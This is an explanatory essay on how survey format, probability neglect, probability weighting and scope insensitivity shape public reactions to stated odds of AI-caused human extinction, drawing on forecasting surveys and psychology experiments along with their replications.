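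The largest format effect in research on extinction comes from a survey of 912 college graduates, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament collected estimates of the chance of various catastrophes from about 100 subject experts and about 100 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in predicting political and economic events.

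The graduates first gave percentages, like everyone else. The institute then went back to the same group and showed them ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. After that, it asked them to give the chance of each catastrophe as "1 in X", filling in the X.

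| Group and question | Median for human extinction by 2100 | Median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government would reach very different answers about how much to spend on prevention depending on which figure it used.

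The survey can't show which change lowered the estimates, because the second question differed in two ways. Respondents gave their answers as "1 in X" instead of a percentage, and they saw examples, several of them very unlikely. A cleaner test would show some people the same examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and have them answer with a percentage. Respondents may also have thought harder the second time.

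In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that when the institute removed the least likely examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. He says they may have been poor at judging small probabilities, or they may only have wanted to convey that the risk was very low. If the second explanation is right, the exact value of X is weak evidence of what they believed.

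Percentages can also misrepresent what people mean. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Karger suspects that people who give low percentages often don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000, because they rarely have to think about events that unlikely.

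Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, closer to Karger's figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, however, and nobody can check which of the graduates' answers was closer to the truth.

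### Polls that ask for a percentage

Most polls about extinction ask for a percentage, which makes it hard to express differences between small probabilities. On a scale of whole percentages, someone who reads a warning and raises their estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 would probably answer 0% both times, so the poll would miss a thousandfold increase. Someone else might choose 1% only because it is the smallest number above zero. Slovic and colleagues saw a related problem with the clinicians, who judged patients less likely to be violent when the answer scale offered more choices among small probabilities. The difference persisted even after instruction in how to make such judgments.

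The research organization Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier poll of Americans on the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Many of the people who said 1% might have given a far smaller probability if the poll had asked for "1 in X". That alone would not have changed the median, because their answers were already below it. The median would have fallen only if people who said 15% or more had also given lower answers.

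The tournament survey doesn't show whether people with high estimates would change them. Half of the graduates initially gave AI a 2% chance or less of causing extinction. If that half had all switched to 1 in 30 million or less, the median would have fallen to about that level even if the other half had kept their original answers. A poll median of 15% might therefore change less than the tournament survey's median did.

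A percentage from a poll is most useful for comparisons. If the median answer to the same question rises from 5% one year to 10% the next, concern about the risk has probably grown, even if people would give different answers in another format. Experts' answers call for the same caution, because the median of 5% among AI researchers also came from a question that asked for a percentage. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters. The format may affect experts less because they have often settled on a number beforehand.

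Karger also suggests that people's views about what to do may vary much less with how the question is asked than their estimates do. A person who answers 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another might support the same AI safety law both times. A poll could test this by also asking about worry and support for such a law.

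## How people weigh a small chance of disaster

A listener who takes "10%" to mean exactly 10% still has to decide how much it matters. By the expected-value benchmark, concern should rise in proportion to the probability, but people seldom react that way. Some react to the disaster and hardly notice the odds, while others treat small odds as zero. If listeners ignore the odds, adding a number to a warning may not change its effect.

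### Fear of what might happen

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little or no weight to how likely it is. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that strong emotion makes it much worse, because people who can picture the worst case focus on it and stop asking how likely it is. He thought that a risk of 1 in 1,000 still troubles people more than a risk of 1 in 100,000, but that the difference is much smaller than it should be.

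Neglecting a probability is different from overestimating it. A vivid picture of a plane crash can make someone overestimate how common crashes are. Sunstein describes neglect in people who become worried and stop flying after a crash that looks like terrorism, even though they admit that the risk is exceedingly small.

According to *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), people react to a risk in two ways at once. They assess how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be, and they also feel an immediate emotion, such as fear or dread. The emotion depends largely on their mental image of the outcome, which is much the same whatever the odds. Someone who daydreams about winning the lottery pictures the same new house whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when the assessment and the emotion conflict, the emotion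 often determines what people do.

Loewenstein and colleagues draw some of their evidence from experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a painful electric shock. The experimenters told participants how likely the shock was and measured their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Participants were more aroused when they expected a stronger shock, but its likelihood made no difference unless they were told it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that fear may respond to the possibility of harm rather than its probability.

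Those shocks were only minutes away, and fear grows as a danger approaches. In another experiment, people who expected a shock in 12 minutes had lower heart rates than those who expected one in 3 or 6. A catastrophe that might come at an unknown time in the next ten years should therefore frighten people less. Loewenstein and colleagues also suspect that people can believe a hazard is serious without feeling much fear when evolution has not prepared them for it, as with global warming. AI is probably another such hazard, in which case a listener may accept the 10% estimate and feel very little fear.

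Worry and decisions may also respond differently to the same number. In Weber and Hsee's study of risky investments, the probabilities of gains and losses affected how much people were willing to pay but had no clear effect on how worried they said they were. This is only suggestive, because a clear effect on one measure and an unclear effect on another do not prove that the two effects differ.

### Paying to avoid an electric shock

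The best-known demonstration of probability neglect is Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked some participants to imagine an experiment with a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" and others to imagine one with a chance of losing $20. The stated chance was either 1% or 99%, and participants gave the most they would pay to avoid taking part.

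| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at 1% | Median payment at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the chance from 1% to 99% multiplied the amount people would pay to avoid losing money by 18, but the amount they would pay to avoid an electric shock by only about 1.4. People treated a 1% chance of a shock almost like a certainty. US Vice President Dick Cheney later asked officials to treat terrorist threats in roughly the same way, an approach known as the "one percent doctrine".

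Rottenstreich and Hsee attribute the difference to emotion, but a simpler explanation is that people find it hard to put a price on a shock. Anyone can see that avoiding a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth very little. A shock has no obvious dollar value, and a person who has to invent one may name a few dollars whatever the probability. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the shock is both more frightening than the loss and harder to price.

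*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated a different study from the same paper. In the original, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favorite movie star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had only a 1% chance of getting their choice, 70% did. With 20 people in each group, the difference was seven choices. Klein and colleagues put the same question to 7,218 people, and 51% chose the kiss when it was certain, compared with 47% when it was unlikely. The effect went from d = 0.74 to d = −0.08, a tiny difference in the opposite direction.

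This replication tested hope for a kiss rather than fear of a shock, and it asked people to choose a prize rather than name a price, so it does not show that the shock result is wrong. But both studies tested the idea that probability matters less when an outcome is emotional, and the replication, the one large test of that idea, did not support it. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other replication of the paper. The $7 and $10 are better treated as an illustration of probability neglect than as a measurement of it.

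Later experiments with a different design support the idea more strongly. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) first asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects. The students then chose between drugs with different risks of these side effects, and between money gambles that replaced each side effect with the amount the student would pay to avoid it.

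Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, and another has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. A student who multiplies each amount by its probability gets expected losses of 3 francs for the first drug and 2.50 francs for the second, and so chooses the second. A student who considers only the worst outcome of each drug chooses the first, because fever is the less bad of the two.

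Students chose between money gambles and between drugs with side effects. They should have chosen the same way in both versions, but they switched 46% of the time. Looking only at the worst outcome was the rule that best described 5% of students for money and 45% for drugs. When Pachur and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 students, the shares were 21% and 76%. Students in the repeat had to click to reveal each outcome and probability. They looked at both equally often for money, but looked at outcomes slightly more often than probabilities for side effects.

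Even so, the students looked at the drugs' probabilities about four times per choice, which suggests that many considered them. A model in which students gave probabilities less weight explained their choices between drugs about as well as the rule that ignores probabilities. Emotional outcomes therefore seem to make probability matter less, though it may still matter. It is unclear how much of this effect comes from emotion, because side effects and shocks are also harder to price than money.

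Makani et al. (2024) cite six laboratory papers in which people made worse decisions about emotional outcomes than about unemotional ones. One is the original paper by Rottenstreich and Hsee. Four of the other five list Pachur or Suter, who have worked together, as first author. More tests by independent researchers would make the finding more convincing.

Sunstein's own experiment is closer to a public warning because it varied the description and the number separately. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and half of the students read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The average amount students would pay was higher for the larger risk, rising from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. The smaller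 percentage increase with the gruesome description fits probability neglect, but with about 20 students in each group the difference was not statistically significant. Even with the plain description, students would pay far less than ten times as much to eliminate a risk ten times as large, so strong emotion can't be the only reason people are insensitive to small probabilities.

### How much a 10% chance counts

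Probability weighting is the pattern in which people's choices treat small probabilities as larger than stated and large ones as smaller. It is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight w that a stated probability p receives:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. Smaller values of g give small probabilities more weight. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated g = 0.69 from choices about hypothetical amounts of money.

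For a 10% chance, p^g is 0.204 and (1 − p)^g is 0.930. They add up to 1.134, which becomes 1.200 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.204 by 1.200 gives a weight of 0.17. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

| Stated probability | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 1.3 |
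| 50% | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.9 |

These weights describe people's choices rather than their beliefs about how likely something is. Someone who gives a 10% risk a weight of 0.17 would still tell a pollster that the risk is 10%.

The formula gives every small probability too much weight but makes the relative differences between them too small. Doubling a risk from 10% to 20% increases its weight by only about half, and a tenfold increase from 1% to 10% multiplies the weight by a little more than four. If this holds for AI, a researcher who changes a public estimate from 10% to 20% should expect much less than twice the concern.

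The first percentage point of probability adds the most to the weight people give an outcome. Going from 0% to 1% adds 0.04, while going from 49% to 50% adds about 0.006. Loewenstein and colleagues think fear explains this, because an outcome that people had not worried about starts to worry them once it is possible. The same pattern appears when people pay to reduce a risk. In a study by Viscusi and Magat, people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the cut from 15 to 5 prevents twice as many poisonings.

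Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5% would lower its weight in people's decisions by about 0.06, while reducing it from 5% to zero would lower that weight by 0.11. A campaign that promises to eliminate the risk therefore has an advantage over one that promises to halve it, even if halving it is more realistic.

The choices that led Kahneman and Tversky to prospect theory have replicated well. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that researchers put the original questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16 of 17. For example, most people prefer an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000. The 1992 formula gives the 80% a weight of 0.67, and 0.67 × $4,000 is about $2,700, which makes the gamble look better than the certain loss. At 10% the formula makes people cautious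 instead. A 10% chance of losing $4,000 has an expected cost of $400, but its weight makes it feel more like $680, so people should be willing to pay extra for insurance. (Both calculations assume that losing twice as much money feels twice as bad.)

The replication supports the general pattern for money, but it does not show that 0.69 is the right value for human extinction. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that nothing in prospect theory suggests that the relative weights of two probabilities change dramatically with the kind of risk. Under the theory, a 10% chance of a fine and a 10% chance of extinction should get the same weight, and only the size of the loss should differ. Probability neglect, however, implies that a more frightening outcome also changes how much the probability counts.

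In Rottenstreich and Hsee's study, the formula fits what people would pay to avoid a possible $20 loss much better than what they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock. For the $20 loss, it predicts payments of about $0.80 at a 1% chance and $18.90 at a 99% chance, close to the actual $1 and $18. For the shock, a payment of $10 at a 99% chance implies about $0.42 at 1%, but the median was $7.

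### People who treat a small risk as zero

Some people give a small risk no weight at all. In 1993, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey reported that the amounts people would pay for insurance against unlikely losses fell into two groups. In Sunstein's summary, people treat a risk below some threshold as essentially zero and pay little or nothing to insure against it, but they pay far more than the expected loss to insure against a risk above the threshold.

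An average can hide the split between people who ignore a risk and people who are very worried about it. If the expected loss is $1, and half of the customers pay nothing while the other half pay $4, the average payment is $2. People then appear to have treated the risk as twice as large as it was, although nobody did. Some of the apparent mild overweighting in group averages could come from mixing these two groups.

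People may ignore a risk when it is expressed as a very small number. In a study Sunstein cites, 90% of people who were given the risk of a single car trip as 0.00000025 said they would not wear a seat belt. He thinks an individual can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a government cannot, because if 200 million people each face that risk, about 400 of them will die. With extinction, the same event threatens both the individual and the public, so a person who ignores the risk privately has little reason to expect others to take it seriously.

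Few people would treat a 10% risk as zero if they believed the figure, but they may first discount it because they doubt its source. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that AI researchers are right about the 10%, and that otherwise there is no risk, ends up with an estimate of 0.5% and may treat that as zero.

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev reported in 2004 that people who read the odds of a gamble tend to give rare outcomes too much weight, while people who learn the odds by trying it repeatedly tend to give them too little. This is partly because a rare outcome often doesn't occur in a few tries. If each try has a 10% chance of a loss, someone who tries seven times has about a 48% chance of never seeing one (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

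A figure such as Hubinger's is a description of the risk, so on its own it should encourage people to give the risk too much weight. But people also experience AI every day, and each day without a catastrophe adds to their experience of AI as safe. If the risk over ten years were 10% and constant, the chance of no catastrophe in the first five years would be about 95%. After those five years, many people might feel that experience had proved the warning wrong, although it would be only weak evidence against it.

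### Whether 10% sounds high or low

Evaluability is how easily a person can tell whether a number is high or low without something to compare it with. Very small probabilities are hard to judge this way. For a 2001 paper, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman asked people about the risk of a deadly accident at a chemical plant. Sunstein reports that the average amount people would pay for insurance did not differ between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. It was also about the same for risks of 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000. Each person saw only one of these figures and did not know what figures others saw.

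People told the risks apart only when the researchers gave them detailed descriptions of other hazards at different points on a probability scale for comparison. Showing people two numbers may not be enough. In a study by Jones-Lee and colleagues, people were willing to pay only 20% more to reduce a risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger reduction should have been worth about three times as much to them.

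Comparisons also do little to offset emotion. Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that does not. Outrage affected how threatened people felt and whether they intended to act about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, outrage still had nearly as much effect as a 2,000-fold difference.

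A 10% chance is much easier to judge than a 1 in 100,000 chance, because people encounter 10% chances often. But they mostly encounter them when little is at stake, such as when deciding whether to take an umbrella, and many wouldn't take one for a 10% chance of rain. Few people have had to decide what to do about a 10% chance of dying.

A 10% risk of catastrophe from AI is easier to judge when it is compared with the risk of a plane crash. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half of its engineers had said there was a 10% chance it would crash and kill everyone. Fewer than one in a million commercial flights has a fatal accident, so this plane would be more than 100,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. A 10% chance of rain seems low, but the same chance of a crash seems outrageous even to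 readers who don't know the accident rate, because they already expect planes to be extremely safe.

The plane comparison also compresses ten years of risk into a few hours. A constant 10% risk over ten years is about 1 in 35,000 per day. A plane with that risk on each flight would still be far more dangerous than a normal one, but 1 in 35,000 sounds much less alarming than 10%. A passenger can also decline to board, whereas nobody can personally opt out of the risk of extinction, and stopping AI development would mean giving up its benefits. Someone who would never board the plane may therefore still think developing AI is worth the risk.

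Most people would probably refuse to board a plane if engineers said it had a 10% chance of crashing, but they would probably also refuse at 1%, or even 0.1%, so their refusal doesn't show that they weighed the number. It could be probability neglect, caused by picturing the crash, or it could be good sense, since all three risks are far too high for an ordinary trip. To find out whether the number matters, a researcher would need to ask about smaller risks too, or ask how much money people would want in return for boarding.

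### What the accounts predict for a 10% risk

The predictions below assume the reader believes the stated figure. They don't account for a separate problem, which is that people's feelings don't rise as fast as the number of deaths.

| Account | Weight of a 10% risk | Effect of raising it to 20% | Effect of adding "10%" to "AI could kill us all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.10 | Doubles concern | Raises concern if the reader had assumed less than 10%, lowers it if more |
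| Probability weighting | About 0.17 | Raises concern by about half | Same direction as expected value, but usually a smaller proportional change |
| Probability neglect and risk as feelings | Close to that of a much larger risk, if the reader is afraid | Changes worry very little | Very little, unless the number draws attention to the odds |
| Treating small risks as zero | Zero or well above 0.10, depending on the reader's threshold | None, unless 20% crosses the threshold | Large for readers who cross their threshold, small for others |
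| Evaluability | Depends on the comparison the reader has in mind | Small, unless the reader sees both figures | Depends on whether the reader thinks of rain or a plane crash |

Probability neglect is hard to reconcile with the claim that numbers reduce worry. If frightened people ignored probability completely, adding "10%" could not make them less worried. Yet Sunstein advises governments that want to raise concern about a genuine danger to draw attention to the worst case and not to emphasize statistics and probabilities. For this advice to work, seeing a number has to make people think about the odds when they would otherwise have reacted to the image of the worst case.

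There is some evidence that stating a probability makes people think about it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study by Hogarth and Kunreuther of people deciding whether to buy protection such as a product warranty. People included the probability of a breakdown in their reasoning when the researchers gave it, but otherwise did not think about it and justified their choices with reasons such as peace of mind. Stating a 10% chance of catastrophe could similarly draw attention to the 90% chance of survival. But a broken appliance is hardly frightening, and thinking about a probability does not always reduce concern.

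Probability weighting and probability neglect also make different predictions about smaller numbers. If two groups read the same warning, one with a 1% risk and the other with a 10% risk, the weighting formula predicts that the second group will give the risk about four times as much weight, while strong neglect predicts almost no difference. An experiment could test this with a vivid and a plain version of the warning. If people are neglecting probability, the difference between the 1% and 10% groups should be smaller for the vivid version.

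The result may depend on which kind of urgency researchers measure. Worry could be almost the same at 1% and 10% while support for an expensive law is much higher at 10%, because people may fear any possible catastrophe but still consider the odds when they have to pay to prevent it. Researchers would also need to look at individual answers, not just the average. If the number makes half of the readers dismiss the risk and the other half take it much more seriously, the average may barely change.

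## Why concern does not grow with the number of deaths

If every death counts equally, the loss of all 8 billion people is a thousand times as bad as the loss of 8 million, but few people feel nearly a thousand times as much concern. Psychic numbing is the decline in feeling per victim as the number of victims grows. Scope insensitivity is the related tendency to place nearly the same value on preventing a harm even when its size changes many times over. Both are responses to the size of a loss rather than its probability.

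### What numbing research leaves out

Experiments on psychic numbing mostly vary the number of victims, while p(doom) is a probability, so they don't directly show that a figure such as 10% makes people care less about extinction. "AI could kill everyone" and "there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" describe the same number of deaths. A reader who is numb to 8 billion deaths would be numb to them in both sentences, so numbing alone can't explain why one sentence would worry people less than the other.

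A broader version of the argument is that statistics of any kind fail to stir emotion. Slovic (2006), in *If I Look at the Mass I Will Never Act*, calls the death tolls of genocides "human beings with the tears dried off" and argues that they fail to move people to act. But a death toll replaces individual victims, whereas "10%" would be added to a sentence that mentions no individuals. Whether a percentage also dulls emotion needs to be tested separately.

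### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The most famous demonstration of scope insensitivity followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Exxon expected the government to use surveys to put a price on the damage, so it paid for research into whether such surveys work. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 visitors to two shopping malls in Georgia how much their households would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Each visitor read that the nets would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

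| Birds saved | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

Survey respondents said they would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, and the difference was not statistically significant. Desvousges later wrote that the result surprised him because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

The study has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 29% of the answers, including refusals to name an amount, zeros that seemed to be protests, and implausibly large sums. Carson (1997), an economist who defends this kind of survey, points out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that the questionnaires also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who cared about the population rather than individual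 birds could reasonably see little difference between the first two.

A few very large answers also affected the averages. When Carson analyzed the data without the top and bottom 10% of answers, payments rose with the percentage of birds saved, from about $47 near 0% to about $64 at 2%. Other researchers gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud. The average payments were $84, $62 and $122 as the number of birds increased. Without the two largest answers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88, so they at least rose with the number of birds.

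Carson still counts the original study as evidence of insensitivity, but he thinks better surveys can usually avoid it and points to more than 30 other tests. These tests measure only whether people will pay more for a larger benefit, not whether they will pay enough more. In one that Carson cites, people offered an average of $29 to protect a single wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, which together had about ten times the acreage. This counts as sensitivity to scope, even though the offers grew far less than the acreage did.

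### The same lives in a larger camp

People may respond differently to the deaths of birds and humans, and may not want to put a price on either. In the first study in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996), 54 students played officials of a small country choosing between aid programs. Two of the programs would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each program against a plan to repair roads or create jobs at home, on a scale from −6 to +6, and never compared the two directly. The small-camp program scored 0.45 on average and the large-camp program −0.20.

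In the second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. Students would send the plane to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large camp 59% of the time. These figures leave out students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.

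Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated both studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The second study's result held in both replications. Camp size accounted for 62% of the relevant variation in ratings in one and 24% in the other, compared with 55% in the original. The first study's result did not hold in any of three replications, and people significantly preferred to save lives in the larger camp, the opposite of the original result.

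The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. In the first, people weighed refugees against needs at home, and Ziano and colleagues discuss favoritism toward one's own country as a possible influence. In the second, the descriptions made the proportion prominent by stating that the plane would raise the share of clean water needs met from 5% to 50% in a small camp but only from 5% to 7% in a large one. People seem to value saving a large proportion of those in danger when the proportion is prominent, but not in every kind of comparison.

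Both studies also held the number of lives saved constant and varied the number left in danger. Preventing extinction would save everyone in danger, so a preference for saving a large proportion of people at risk should increase support for it. The same preference could reduce support for more modest policies. Reducing the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% prevents 80 million expected deaths, but it may seem to remove only a small part of the danger.

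### Two curves

In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) proposes two curves for how people value lives as the number at risk grows. On the first, each additional life adds less value than the one before. Saving one person matters a great deal when nobody else is in danger, but saving 88 people feels much the same as saving 87. Slovic compares this with the senses, where a whisper that is audible in a quiet room can't be heard in a noisy one.

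A simple formula for this curve is

v(x) = x^b

where x is the number of deaths, v is how bad they feel, and b is a number between 0 and 1. One death has a value of 1 whatever b is. If b were exactly 1, every death would count equally. If b is 0.5, four times as many deaths feel only twice as bad, because the square root of 4 is 2.

| Deaths | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
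| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 19 |
| 8 million | 8 million | 2,828 | 162 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 89,443 | 1,476 |

Extinction feels about 32 times as bad as 8 million deaths if b is 0.5, but only 9 times as bad if b is 0.32.

The value of 0.32 comes from a study by Summers and colleagues of how large people perceive the death tolls of wars to be. It implies that a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues say three times, which would require an exponent of 0.5.) The exponent b depends on how the tolls are presented, however. When Summers and colleagues gave the same tolls as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, b rose to 0.99 and the numbing almost disappeared.

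By this formula, people who are numb to large numbers of deaths should also be less concerned about a 10% risk of extinction than they would be if they judged it by expected value. By expected value, a 10% chance of losing 8 billion people is as bad as the certain loss of 800 million. With b at 0.5, the chance of extinction scores 0.1 × 89,443, or about 8,900, while the certain loss scores about 28,300. Even if people give the 10% a weight of 0.17, as probability weighting suggests, the chance of extinction scores only about 15,200. But b doesn't measure what probability people assume when a warning doesn't give one, so we can't use it to predict whether adding "10%" would make them more or less concerned.

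On Slovic's second curve, feeling rises at first and then falls rather than levelling off, so people care less about a large group than about a small one. No value of b above zero produces this curve, because x^b always increases with x. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also distinguishes compassion that flattens from compassion that fades.

Slovic illustrates the collapse of concern with the 1994 Rwandan genocide, in which about 800,000 people died in 100 days while other countries did little. Governments had many other reasons to stay out, including the cost and danger of sending troops, so their inaction is weak evidence of how people felt about the deaths. Experiments on charitable donations test the idea more directly.

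### One child or many

The identified-victim effect is the tendency to give more to help one particular person than to help a group or an anonymous mass. Slovic describes an Israeli study by Kogut and Ritov in which some people saw a picture of eight children who needed $300,000 for cancer treatment. Others saw only one of these children, who needed the same sum. Donations were much higher for the single child.

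*Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports a related experiment that comes closer to testing whether numbers reduce urgency. Participants could donate part of a $5 payment to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story seemed to reduce donations.

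These results have not held up well. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found that the average identified-victim effect was tiny (r = 0.05, or roughly d = 0.1). In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman found signs that journals had favored positive results. They then repeated the Rokia experiment with about a thousand people. Rokia's story drew no larger donations than the statistics did, and adding the statistics to her story made no detectable difference. However, the donations were hypothetical, whereas participants in the original experiment gave real money, so the replication is not conclusive. Majumder and colleagues repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments and also found no advantage for a single victim.

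The evidence still supports scope insensitivity, because Maier and colleagues' participants gave about as much to one child as to millions. The evidence that concern levels off as deaths increase is therefore much better than the evidence that it falls. The Rokia experiment was also the best support in this research for the idea that adding a number to an emotional message weakens it, but even its numbers were counts of hungry people rather than probabilities.

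### Fear that stops rising at 100 deaths

Donors decide how much to help strangers, but extinction threatens readers themselves and everyone they know. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) reports nine experiments on this kind of threat. In the first, 83 Spanish students imagined an unknown disease that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and rated how afraid they would be from 0 to 10. Fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. The same pattern appeared for a factory accident and an earthquake.

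Some of these experiments were very small. Two had only 30 participants spread over three death tolls, far too few to rule out a modest increase between 100 and 1,000 deaths. The results are more persuasive together, because the reported differences between 100 and 1,000 deaths are all close to zero, some positive and some negative. Average fear never rose above 8, so participants still had room on the scale to report more. They could also tell 100 from 1,000. In another experiment, people said that losing 1,000 euros would upset them clearly more than losing 100.

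Galesic and Garcia-Retamero propose that fear peaks when a threat could kill about as many people as there are in a typical social circle (the family, friends and colleagues a person sees regularly). For most of human history, losing this group could be fatal, so people who feared such losses may have been more likely to survive. When the researchers asked 86 Americans how many deaths would make them maximally afraid, the median answer was 100, and the median size of their own social circles was 77.

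The individual answers support this explanation less than the medians do. The correlation between the size of a person's circle and the number of deaths that person found most frightening was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero acknowledge that people may simply find it hard to imagine groups of more than about 100.

In an article for the British Academy, Christopher Olivola offers a different explanation, that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Most deadly events kill few people, so a rise from 10 deaths to 100 moves an event past many remembered disasters, while a rise from 100,000 to a million moves it past very few. On this account, a catastrophe deadlier than any a person remembers would rank highest whether it killed 500 million people or everyone.

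A higher death toll in a person's town also raises that person's own chance of dying. In a town of 100,000, a disease that kills 100 people gives the average resident a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and one that kills 1,000 gives a 1 in 100 chance. The participants' fear did not respond to this tenfold increase in personal risk either. Their answers may reflect probability neglect as well as insensitivity to the number of victims, and the experiments cannot separate the two.

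The participants were also predicting their fear rather than feeling it. Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* describes research by Dunn and Ashton-James in which people expected to feel sadder about a larger death toll, but the sadness people actually felt did not change with the toll in the same way. If fear works like sadness, real fear could level off even sooner.

An extinction warning covers everyone the reader knows, so it should be as frightening as any death toll can be. But it may be no more frightening than a warning about a disease that would kill a few hundred people in the reader's town. If the social-circle explanation is right, the phrase "you and everyone you know" is likely to frighten people at least as much as "8 billion people".

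### Extinction and the death of 80% of humanity

The number of deaths is only part of what makes extinction bad, since extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Slovic accounts for this in one of his models of how people *should* value lives, a curve that bends upward when further deaths would wipe out a whole group. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people see extinction this way.

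Schubert and colleagues described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. People who chose the second were treating extinction as uniquely bad, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them.

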